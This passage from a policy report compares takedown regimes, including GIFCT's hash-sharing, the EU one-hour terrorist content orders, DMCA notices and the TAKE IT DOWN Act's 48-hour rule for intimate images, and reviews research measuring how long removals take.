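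The log records the day of each activation but not the hour, so it cannot show whether GIFCT took twenty minutes or ten hours to declare an incident. In the Christchurch case, the gap between those two times would have covered hundreds of thousands of uploads. The dates are not entirely reliable either. GIFCT's annual report dates the activation for a stabbing in Eskişehir, Turkey, to both 12 August and 21 August 2024. The log lists five activations for 2024, but GIFCT's report for that year counted seven. In a 2023 handbook, a GIFCT working group suggested that companies consider recording the time taken to activate the framework and the number of false positives.

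Despite these gaps, GIFCT's framework is the nearest thing that platforms have to a shared incident response. Declaring an incident alerts every member at once that moderators should drop other work to find copies of a new video, which a standing hash list does not do. The framework also settles who decides, who contacts governments and who reviews the material, so companies don't have to negotiate these tasks during an attack. Formally ending the incident lets staff know when they can return to normal work and prompts them to examine what went wrong.

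In a Digital Footprint Incident, members share what they know about an attacker's online presence and methods. This type of incident may be the most useful precedent for AI agents, whose actions often leave no file to hash.

Governments have built similar procedures. The Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* describes one that links New Zealand's agencies with companies and civil society groups when seriously harmful material has spread widely across countries or platforms. The procedure connects to an international protocol developed in response to the Christchurch attack.

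### The European Union's one-hour order

GIFCT's members set no deadline for one another to remove a file, but EU law does. Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since 7 June 2022, lets a national authority order a host to remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. Albus describes the regulation in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* as the first EU law to impose binding rules on how hosts moderate illegal content.

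Spain issued the first two orders on 24 April 2023. One concerned a document on Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks, and the other a video of Islamic State fighters on the Internet Archive, a digital library. Both hosts complied within the hour. By the end of that year six countries had issued at least 349 orders, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany issued 249 of them, all after the Hamas attack on Israel that October.

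Authorities usually send a referral, which is a request that a host may refuse, before they issue a removal order. They sent almost 190,000 referrals and issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to a Commission evaluation summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). German orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025. *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, attributes the fall to hosts removing more material after referrals. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of the law's effect, since the possibility of an order may persuade a host to accept a referral.

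The Commission's evaluation found that hosts took material down after 92 per cent of orders, but that figure doesn't show how many met the one-hour deadline. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre (WODC), found that hosts obeyed almost all of about 330 orders from 2024 and 2025 within the hour, and that the authority imposed no fines.

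Most of the delay comes before the order. The Dutch authority's staff search for material by hand, several reviewers usually assess each item, and the authority consults the police to avoid disrupting an investigation. The host's one-hour deadline starts only when it receives the order. Suppose staff find a video at nine on Monday morning and send the order at three on Tuesday afternoon. A host that removes the video at 3.40 pm has complied within 40 minutes, but the video was online for more than 30 hours after staff found it. About three-quarters of the items that the Dutch staff flag never lead to an order, because they do not clearly meet the legal definition or have already disappeared.

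Orders for individual items would also have done little against the Christchurch video. Users tried to upload it to Facebook alone an average of more than 60,000 times an hour on the first day, and no authority could have found and assessed each copy. The regulation has a second power that suits such cases better, which lets an authority require a host to take preventive measures of its own if the authority decides that the host is exposed to terrorist content. German hosts removed 10,562 items through such measures in 2025. The Dutch authority has never used this power because it lacks a clear framework for deciding when to use it and what measures would be enough.

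### How one wrong entry spreads

The main objection to GIFCT's database is that companies share hashes under disputed definitions and with little outside scrutiny, so one company's mistake can reach many platforms. For example, an armed group might film its fighters killing prisoners, and a witness might upload the video to document a war crime. A moderator who sees the group's logo might label the video as glorification and add its hash to the database. If a news organisation and a human rights archive then post the same file on other platforms, both uploads will match, because a hash contains no information about who posted a file or why.

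This is a greater danger here than with child abuse images because judging terrorist content depends so much on context. Three-quarters of the behavioural labels in the database are for glorification, which requires judging a video's message as well as its contents. The graphic violence label covers roughly another 350,000 hashes, and reporters and investigators may need footage of real violence.

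The rules for journalism also conflict. According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Terrorism [EU]*, EU law does not treat material as terrorist content if its purpose is journalism, education, art or research. But after Christchurch, Facebook banned even short segments of the video in news reports. New Zealand's authorities also considered news edits illegal, although people could apply for an exemption, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *The Department’s response to the Christchurch terrorism attack video*. If a company following the strictest of these rules adds the hash of a broadcaster's clip to the database, the clip will also produce a match at companies that follow a more permissive rule.

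Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often receives less scrutiny. If moderators wrongly list Arabic-language videos more often than others, a shared database would spread that bias to companies whose own staff might have judged the videos correctly.

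GIFCT replies that no entry removes anything by itself, since each member makes its own decision. This is a substantial protection when a person reviews the match, but a company can also decide in advance to remove every match. Sonderby's statement shows that Facebook did this with videos that looked similar to the Christchurch original. GIFCT publishes figures on the database's hashes and labels, but not on matches, the removals that follow or how many of those removals members later reverse. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how often one company's error leads to removals on other platforms.

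The EU's system has had little independent testing either. Nobody has appealed against a Dutch order, so no court has examined how the authority interprets the law. In Germany, users filed 42 complaints about the 10,562 items that hosts removed through preventive measures, and hosts restored seven items. There might be few complaints because the decisions were accurate, but people may also hesitate to contest a removal that labels their post as terrorist content.

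GIFCT has made several changes that bear on these criticisms. Its labels let a company, for example, act on attackers' livestreams but treat glorification more cautiously. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, and GIFCT (2024) reports workshops to encourage this. GIFCT also commissioned recommendations on accuracy and transparency from START, an American terrorism research consortium, and planned to carry them out during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. It has trained members in human rights and has an Independent Advisory Committee.

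By the end of 2025, only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback, which left more than 2.3 million without any. Nearly all of the feedback agreed with the entry. If a member objects, the company that added the hash may remove it but doesn't have to. Feedback comes only from other members, because outsiders have no access to the database. A journalist can appeal to the platform that removed a video, but a successful appeal does not oblige any other company to restore its copy.

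Checking could also be done by one organisation that keeps the original files, as with a smaller hash list from Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material. It has produced 213,512 hashes from its own archive of 53,990 files, using both human reviewers and software to classify the material. Because it holds the files and is responsible for the entries, its staff can recheck a disputed item. GIFCT's members delete their original files after varying periods to comply with privacy law. GIFCT lets them decide whether to withdraw the hash as well, and only some do. If the hash remains after the original is deleted, it is hard to check whether the entry was right.

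Deletion is also a problem for investigators. The EU regulation requires hosts to preserve removed material so that authorities can request it, while under GIFCT's voluntary scheme each company follows its own retention policy. If a company has deleted a video by the time a war crimes investigator asks for it, the hash can help identify another copy but can't restore the video.

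## Removal on notice: copyright law and the 48-hour rule for intimate images

Under a notice-and-removal law, the person who complains makes the first judgement about what should come down, whereas child-protection charities and GIFCT's member companies decide what goes on their own hash lists. The United States passed one such law for copyright in 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and another for intimate images in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The newer law sets hosts a firm deadline but leaves out most of the DMCA's protections for people whose files are wrongly reported.

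### How a copyright notice works

A host that follows the procedure in Section 512 of the DMCA doesn't have to pay damages for its users' copyright infringements. It may refuse a notice, but the copyright owner can then sue it over that item, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work.

Suppose a student posts a film review that includes clips from the film, and the studio objects:

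1. The studio sends the video site a signed notice. It has to identify the film, give the video's location and its own contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
2. The site removes the video "expeditiously". The law gives no number of hours.
3. The site promptly tells the student, who may send a counter-notice. In it the student declares, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The student must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the authority of a federal court.
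4. The site forwards the counter-notice to the studio. It then restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio reports that it has gone to court.

The video therefore stays offline for about two weeks after the counter-notice, even if the studio never replies. The delay may not matter for a film review, but a campaign video removed ten days before an election can't return in time. Some people with a good case will also hesitate to give a large company their home address and risk a lawsuit.

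The studio risks less. It must swear only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. If it knowingly makes a false claim of infringement, the student can sue for damages and legal costs, but it is hard to prove what the studio knew. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a dispute over a 29-second home video of a small child dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that before sending a notice, copyright owners must consider fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, such as for criticism. But the court also held that an honest belief that the copying is not fair use is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable.

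The DMCA does not require hosts to monitor what users store, so a second copy at another address needs another notice. Large copyright owners therefore hire companies that use software to search for copies and send notices in bulk.

### Errors in 108 million copyright requests

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) checked what these bulk senders were asking for by comparing a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests with the material each one complained about. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that Lumen, a public archive of such notices, received over six months in 2013. Almost all of those requests concerned Google's web search.

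In 4.2 per cent of cases, the material was not the work the sender claimed to own. If the same rate held for the whole collection, about 4.5 million requests targeted the wrong material. The rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus one percentage point.

The researchers also found that 28.4 per cent of requests raised clear questions about their validity, such as a possible fair-use defence or a description too vague to locate the material. Some of these requests were probably justified, so the share of all requests that a careful judge would have rejected could lie anywhere between about 4 per cent and a third.

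A separate sample from Google's image search looked much worse, with 70 per cent of requests open to question. But one person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and without them the share fell to just over a third. When a request form is free and open to anyone, one determined sender can create much of a host's workload.

The researchers also interviewed hosts and copyright owners. Small hosts typically had a person read each notice, while the largest received so many that they relied on software. Hosts said they removed material when unsure, because a wrong refusal could expose them to ruinous damages. They rarely received counter-notices, but that is weak evidence that the removals were correct, since people who can't afford a lawsuit may let a wrongful removal stand.

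These figures are more than ten years old and describe one kind of sender, which used software to match film titles. A woman who reports a nude picture of herself is unlikely to mistake someone else's picture for her own. The copyright study is still useful because it found that hosts tend to remove material when refusing is risky and removal has no downside for them.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

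The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. This provision took effect when Donald Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025. The act also requires platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them a year to prepare.

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for material that users post. It also applies to any service that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper site with a comment section. Non-profit organisations are not exempt, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, normally has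 no authority over them.

The person shown in the picture, or somebody authorised to act for that person, can make a request. It has to be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent, with any relevant details
- contact information

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says that people without an account have the same right to complain. It also advises platforms to give each request a number and to explain any refusal.

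The removal duty seems to cover AI-generated pictures, but this is less certain than most descriptions of the law suggest. The criminal part has separate offences for authentic pictures and for "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis by lawyers who advise Congress, explains that a court could read this as leaving fakes out, or could include them because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC takes the second view, which seems more natural given that definition.

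It is also unclear whether the duty covers private messages. The duty applies to pictures "published" on a platform, and the Act doesn't define "published". The FTC includes messaging services in its guidance, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might decide that sending a picture to one person isn't publishing it.

### Known identical copies

Within the same 48 hours, a platform must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". This goes further than copyright law because the victim doesn't have to find and report every copy. How much further depends on the meaning of "reasonable efforts", "known" and "identical", which are all undefined. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, says the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear.

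If a woman reports a picture at nine on Monday morning, the platform must remove it by nine on Wednesday morning. If another user posted the same file last month, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove that copy, at least if it counts as known. A platform that has hashed everything it stores can find the second copy in moments. One that has never computed a hash might argue that it didn't know of any copies, but accepting that argument would reward platforms for not looking. The FTC's guidance weakens the argument, since it says that platforms must find duplicates.

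A third user has posted the picture with a caption across the bottom. The caption means the file is no longer identical, so the platform would need a perceptual hash to recognise the picture. Orrick advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing, but a platform that catches only exact copies could plausibly claim to have met the law's literal requirements.

On Thursday a fourth user uploads the original file again. The Act does not require the platform to block it, so the woman may have to send a new request and wait up to another 48 hours. The FTC suggests only that platforms "consider" using hashes to stop material from reappearing. The law therefore requires platforms to remove material on notice and make a limited search for copies, but leaves blocking re-uploads voluntary.

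### Protection against false complaints

The Act contains no counter-notice and no penalty for a false request. The table sets its rules beside those for copyright.

| | Copyright (DMCA, section 512) | Intimate images (TAKE IT DOWN Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or an authorised representative |
| What the sender must swear to | Authority to act for the owner | Nothing |
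| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours at most |
| Copies elsewhere on the service | No duty to look | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Poster's right to reply | Counter-notice, then restoration unless the owner sues | None in the Act |
| Penalty for a false complaint | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act |
| Host that fails to act | Loses its protection from damages for that item | Civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation |

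A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is safe from lawsuits over the removal if the circumstances made the posting look unlawful, but it may have to pay the civil penalty for leaving an unlawful picture online. Under the FTC's general rules, each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so a ten-day delay over one picture could cost as much as $530,880.

A moderator might think a removal request has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being valid. If the FTC were certain to impose the maximum penalty for a wrong refusal, refusing would still have an expected cost of about $53. One post rarely earns a platform close to that, so a company interested only in money would remove it. The actual risk is lower, because the FTC pursues few cases and the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". Even so, the platform has no comparable financial reason to keep a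 lawful picture online.

However, a counter-notice on the copyright model would be a poor remedy. The material goes back online unless the complainant sues, and a victim of intimate image abuse may lack the money for a lawsuit and have strong reasons to avoid one. The procedure can also reveal the complainant's identity to the person who posted the picture. A better safeguard would keep the picture offline while a second moderator considers the poster's objection, and would penalise people who knowingly lie in a takedown request. The Act does not prevent platforms from offering such an appeal.

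### The free-speech objection

Critics argue that the removal duty covers lawful speech. The removal section omits three limits that apply to the criminal offence involving an adult. The offence applies only if the picture is not a matter of public concern and the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The prosecution must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the defendant intended it to.

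If a woman bares her breasts at a street protest, a news photographer who posts a picture of her commits no crime under the Act, because the woman exposed herself voluntarily in public. But she never consented to the posting, so she could send a removal request that meets every formal requirement. The platform then has 48 hours to decide whether the request is valid. It could be penalized for leaving the photograph up, but it has immunity for taking it down. The photographer has no right under the Act to contest the result.

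The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this objection before the law passed, as did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse. The Initiative welcomed the new criminal offense but regretted that Congress had combined it with a removal procedure so open to misuse. Critics also feared that powerful people would use the procedure to remove pictures they disliked. They could point to Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

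The bill's sponsors, led by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, replied that they had drafted it narrowly to avoid chilling lawful speech. They pointed out that a computer-generated picture counts only if a reasonable person would take it for real, which should protect obvious satire. This is a good answer for the criminal offence, where prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws. The answer is weaker for the removal duty, where a company decides within two days and may never hear from the person who posted the picture. The state rulings don't settle the objection to that duty, because the laws they upheld had no comparable procedure.

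A platform that wrongly removes the protest photograph can restore it a week later, but if it wrongly leaves a private picture online for that week, strangers may download copies that nobody can recall. This is a strong reason to remove an image first and review the request afterwards. The request still needs review, though, and the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

### Enforcement since May 2026

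According to Orrick, the FTC began by sending reminders on 11 May 2026 to at least 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Discord and Reddit. When the duty took effect on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about platforms that ignore a valid request or provide no way to make one. The FTC (2026) also told platforms on its business blog to be prepared to show that they comply.

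The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies behind "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC's letter (2026) alleged that the recipient had no process for requesting removal. It asked for a reply within 48 hours but said the agency had made no formal finding. The FTC did not name the companies publicly.

These letters concern the lack of a complaint form, which is the easiest violation to prove because an investigator can see it by visiting the site. To show that a platform missed the 48-hour deadline, the FTC would need the request, proof that it was valid and a record of when the picture was removed. Victims can supply some of this evidence through the complaints website, and on 23 September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to encourage them to do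 so.

The FTC does not appear to have taken any platform to court under the removal duty so far. In October the FTC (2026) sued a company called Digital Forensics in an ordinary consumer-fraud case that does not test the 48-hour rule. The company sold help to victims of sextortion, a crime in which somebody threatens to publish a person's intimate pictures. The FTC accused it of misleading customers by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

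Prosecutors have moved faster to enforce the law's criminal provisions. The legal blog Inside Privacy reported one conviction and two arrests in the weeks after the removal duty took effect. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Seizing a domain can block access to a whole site, which may do more against a site devoted to such pictures than thousands of separate removal requests.

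Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't state whether that protection still applies when the FTC enforces the removal duty, so the FTC's first case against a platform will probably raise the question. The Congressional Research Service says that a platform might ask a court to dismiss the case under Section 230, and that the FTC might answer that the newer law overrides the older one. If the platform won, the 48-hour rule would be much harder to enforce.

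### Lists that victims fill themselves

A request under the Act applies to only one platform. To stop a picture on many platforms, victims can use StopNCII.org, which is for adults, or NCMEC's *Take It Down*, which is for nude or sexual pictures taken before the person turned 18, even if they are now an adult. Both services collect only hashes, which are computed on the victim's device. NCMEC opened its service in 2023, two years before Congress passed the Take It Down Act.

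Hashing pictures on the user's own device makes people more willing to use the service, since few want to send a nude picture to a stranger. It also avoids a legal risk with pictures of children, because sending one to an organisation could itself count as distributing child sexual abuse material.

Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, Pornhub and the social app Yubo joined NCMEC's service at its launch. StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL has run since 2021, has a wider range of participants, including TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat and Bumble. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that its search engine, Bing, had acted on 268,899 images using StopNCII's hashes. A year later Google announced that it would use the hashes in its search engine too. Search engines can make a picture much harder to find, though they can't delete it from the site that hosts it.

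If no assessor checks entries, anybody can submit anything. A politician could hash an embarrassing but fully clothed photograph, and every participating platform would then look for it. Only a platform that reviews its matches would notice that the photograph doesn't break any rules.

The victim also needs a copy of the picture, so someone who knows only that an ex-partner has filmed them has nothing to hash. These lists miss fake nudes as easily as the charities' lists miss AI-generated abuse images, because a nudify tool can make a new picture of the same victim in seconds.

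The FTC's guidance on the law suggests that when platforms remove a picture, they consider sharing its hash with NCMEC or StopNCII.org so that others can block it too. This would spare victims a great deal of work. But it could also spread mistakes, as GIFCT's database can. A platform might remove the protest photograph only because refusing seemed too risky, and then share its hash.

### Deadlines in Britain, the European Union and India

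Other governments have chosen very different deadlines for intimate images, and most give the person who posted the material some way to object.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Deadline after a complaint | Poster's way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | None in the Act |
| Britain | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | 48 hours | Complaint to the platform under the Online Safety Act |
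| European Union | Digital Services Act | No fixed period | Complaint to the platform, then an independent body |
| India | Information Technology Rules, amended February 2026 | 2 hours | Complaint to the platform, then a government-appointed committee |

Britain's new rule resembles the American one but puts executives at personal risk. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, says executives could be fined or imprisoned if, without reasonable excuse, they fail to remove a picture after the regulator Ofcom has ordered it. The firm says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026, but parts of a British Act often start later than the rest, and the removal duty may be one of them.

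The same Act lets ministers set up an official register of non-consensual intimate images and require internet companies to share hashes of them. If they use this power, Britain will have a legally backed counterpart to StopNCII.org, and ministers will have to decide who checks the entries. StopNCII.org, which is voluntary, leaves that decision to each platform.

The EU's general law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It sets no deadline for intimate images comparable to the one-hour rule for terrorist content. Its safeguards are more detailed than the American ones. Hosts must give users reasons for removals. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and the user can then go to an independent dispute body. After a warning, platforms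 must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. That rule would have applied to a sender who flooded a service with doubtful copyright requests.

India has the shortest deadline. In February 2026 its government cut the time allowed for removing intimate images from 24 hours to two. A platform that wants a person to review each complaint now needs trained staff on duty all night. One with fewer staff will be tempted to remove everything reported and correct mistakes afterwards, so the right to object matters more as the deadline shrinks.

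### What an identical copy of a model would be

None of the American rules on intimate images covers a model file. An adapter trained to produce nude pictures of a particular woman consists of numbers, so on a plain reading it isn't a "visual depiction" of anybody. She could ask a model host to remove sample pictures from the adapter's download page, but the Act gives her no right to have the adapter itself removed. Copyright law can apply to some model files, and companies have sent DMCA notices over leaked weights. Britain has instead made it a crime to supply tools for making fake nudes.

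Suppose lawmakers extended the 48-hour rule to models and kept the words "known identical copies". The woman reports the adapter, and the host removes it. Another user has uploaded the same file under a different name, and its SHA-256 hash matches, so it is plainly identical. A third user has saved the adapter with fewer decimal places. Its hash and most of its numbers are different, but it produces practically the same pictures. A fourth has added the adapter's correction to the base model and uploaded the result as one file, hundreds of times larger than the adapter. A fifth has trained a new adapter on the same photographs of the woman, without copying any numbers from the original.

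In ordinary English, only the renamed file is an identical copy. The woman would probably want the host to remove all four. A rule that covered the altered files would need a measurement that a host could apply to every upload and a threshold for how close two models must be to count as the same. Whether such a measurement exists, and how often it would confuse an altered copy with an innocent model built on the same base, depends on how model fingerprints perform in tests.

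## How long removal takes: what has been measured

Researchers have timed the removal of pictures, videos and fraudulent websites. Some measured from the takedown notice and others from the first posting. Their results range from minutes to years, and much of the variation comes from what they chose to count.

### From posting or from notice

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms file a statement in a public database when they remove an item, giving the date it was posted and the date they acted. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, collected about 513,000 statements from 2024 in which five large platforms gave illegality as the reason. They estimated the average time online at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. These are probably underestimates,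 because the curve they fitted gives little weight to the items that stayed up longest.

Platforms look much faster when their response time is measured from the notice. Most reported a median below 24 hours for 2024. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay occurs before anyone detects or reports the item, and a deadline for answering complaints can't shorten that part. The comparison is rough because the platforms' reports don't separate illegal material from other rule-breaking.

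The averages also mix very different kinds of material. Copyright violations make up 92 per cent of YouTube's statements, so its 286-day average is a poor guide to how it handles abuse. TikTok's average was 5 days for child sexual abuse material and 6 for intimate images. The study excludes the more than 99 per cent of moderated material that platforms label as a breach of their own terms rather than as illegal.

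Both sets of figures come from the companies. The researchers excluded X because its entries in the database showed suspicious patterns, and they could not check the other platforms' dates.

In an outside test of hate-speech complaints, the monitoring group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal posts reported through the channel for ordinary users, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the posts online, so a fast response does not necessarily mean that much is removed. When expert organisations reported illegal content through channels reserved for them, platforms removed over 85 per cent of it.

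### Project Arachnid and the slowest tenth

The largest independent measurement comes from a Canadian charity that runs Project Arachnid, a crawler that automatically visits web pages and compares the hashes of the files it finds with those of verified abuse images. When a file matches, the crawler sends a notice to the company best placed to remove it. It checks again every 24 hours and sends another notice until the file is gone.

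The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021) covers 626,110 images, videos and archives that the charity tried to have removed between 2018 and 2020. The charity sent more than 3.8 million notices, about six per item. The median removal time was one day, but a tenth of the items took 42 days or longer.

The median removal time doesn't reflect the slowest removals, which can account for most of the time that material spends online. If a host removes 90 of 100 pictures after one day and the other ten after 42 days, its median is one day, but the slow ten account for 420 of the 510 picture-days, or 82 per cent. The charity therefore concentrates on the slowest tenth.

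Delays and the share of files that came back both differed greatly between companies. The last column below gives the share of files in the charity's notices that the charity had already flagged to the same company at another address.

| Company | Median removal time | 90 per cent removed within | Flagged before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBam | 1 day | 1 day | 3.2% |
| Imagevenue | 1 day | 1 day | 87.5% |
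| Serverel | 6 days | 60 days | 93.5% |
| NFOrce Entertainment | 8 days | 70 days | 5.9% |
| ColoCrossing | 27 days | 127 days | 35.5% |

Imagevenue removed files as fast as the crawler could measure, but seven in eight of the files it was notified about were repeats, so its removal time alone would give a victim a badly misleading impression. Across all companies, 48 per cent of files (215,709 of 449,070) were repeats.

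The charity counted a repeat only if the new file had the same SHA-1 cryptographic hash, so all these files were exact copies. The true rate would be higher with resized or recompressed copies included. Any host able to read its customers' files could have blocked the exact copies with the simplest form of matching. Some server companies cannot read what their customers store, and the charity suggests that these companies require their customers to do the matching.

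The repeat rate rose from 21 per cent in 2018 to 55 per cent in 2020, but this doesn't prove that hosts became more careless, because the longer the charity kept records, the more likely it was to have seen a file before. Companies are also hard to compare, because one whose users post new material will have few repeats however badly it behaves.

The removal times don't include how long a file was online before the crawler found it, and files sometimes disappear for reasons unrelated to a notice. Most of social media is missing because the crawler cannot access it. The figures by company also leave out the French telecommunications firm Free, whose file-hosting service the charity tracked separately. In May 2021, nearly 3,000 archives that the charity had reported to Free were still available.

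Some of the longest delays involved a group of forums called Trichan, whose operators mostly ignored the notices. The charity turned to the companies that supplied the forums' servers, and the forums moved from one supplier to the next. After a three-month break, they returned with software that slightly changed the pixels of each picture for every visitor, which defeated exact matching. PhotoDNA still recognised the pictures, and the forums closed for good after another supplier dropped them. By their own account, they had gone offline more than two dozen times.

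More recent figures mostly describe the project's scale. *Global project combating online child abuse marks five years*, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, credits the project with removing 10 million images and videos from more than 1,000 companies' services in its first five years.

The IWF also measures how long hosts take to remove material after it notifies them, but its quickest results cover a small share of the material. In 2021 the fastest British removal took three minutes, according to the IWF's *UK hosting volume*. The IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* reports 987 British addresses in 2024. Most were on one website, whose pages went offline within 24 hours of analysts finding and assessing them. But Britain hosted about one in 300 of the addresses that the IWF acted on that year. In 2025 servers in the EU held 63 per cent of the pages, according to MLex's *EU hosts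 63% of world's CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026). A German hotline reports that hosts remove almost all the illegal material it handles within four weeks (heise online's *Illegal content on the internet* (2026)).

What counts as one removal also matters. Many web pages display a picture stored on another company's server, and the IWF's *Geographic Insights* explains that deleting the file there removes it from every page that links to it. A single deletion may therefore remove the picture from a hundred pages.

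### The same pictures under two complaint forms

Studies of real complaints cannot easily separate the effect of the law from the effect of the picture. Researchers at the University of Michigan therefore ran an experiment on X, described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used face-recognition and image-search tools to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts.

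The researchers then complained in the name of the invented women. They reported the posts of five accounts as copyright violations and those of the other five under X's ban on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, with an average of about 20 hours, and temporarily suspended the accounts. In three weeks, it removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

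X handled the copyright complaints in batches, removing all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals should not be counted as 25 separate decisions. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the choice of form made no difference and X cleared five of the ten accounts, the chance that they would be exactly the five reported for copyright is 1 in 252.

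However, a single cause could explain all 25 failures, such as a queue that nobody was reading that month. All the pictures showed young white women, and the new accounts had so few followers that a typical post got seven views. The test shows that X treated the two forms very differently in one period of 2024, but it doesn't establish a removal rate for X in general, let alone for other platforms or for complaints since the 48-hour rule took effect.

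The researchers gave X 17 to 19 days to find the pictures itself before sending the copyright complaints, but X didn't find them. A picture removed 20 hours after the notice had therefore been online for nearly three weeks. In a preliminary test, when the team reported one of two identical pictures, X left the other online, even if the same account had posted both.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a university news article, reports lead author Li's conclusion that "legal pressure works" and platform goodwill doesn't. Li also warns that a law demanding fast removal may cause other material to be removed. The experiment gives some support to that worry, because X granted 25 copyright claims filed under the names of nonexistent people with randomly generated addresses.

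Copyright law works much less well on other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, tracked 1,564 copyright requests about intimate images from the Lumen archive, checking every day whether the pages were still online. Hosts had removed only 4 per cent of the pages within 48 hours of the request, and 53 per cent were still up after 61 days. Google removed pages from its search results faster, about a tenth within 48 hours and nearly all within 61 days.

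These were mostly requests to Google, which people often contact only after the host has ignored them, so the sample probably overrepresents hosts that ignore complaints. But some hosts had received a complaint weeks before the researchers started measuring, so the true delays may be longer. Only 50 of the requests concerned private pictures, and the rest came from performers protecting work they sell. Still, the gap between 25 hours on X and two months elsewhere suggests that a legal duty speeds up removal mainly at companies that expect it to be enforced.

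### Who wants the material gone

An older comparison suggests that the law matters less than the complainant's persistence. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, measured how long several kinds of illegal website survived, including phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. They did their own monitoring of the fraudulent sites and took the dates for child abuse sites from the IWF's logs.

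| Type of site | Who pursued removal | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web hosts, missing from its list | Nobody on its behalf | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
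| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police, country by country | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

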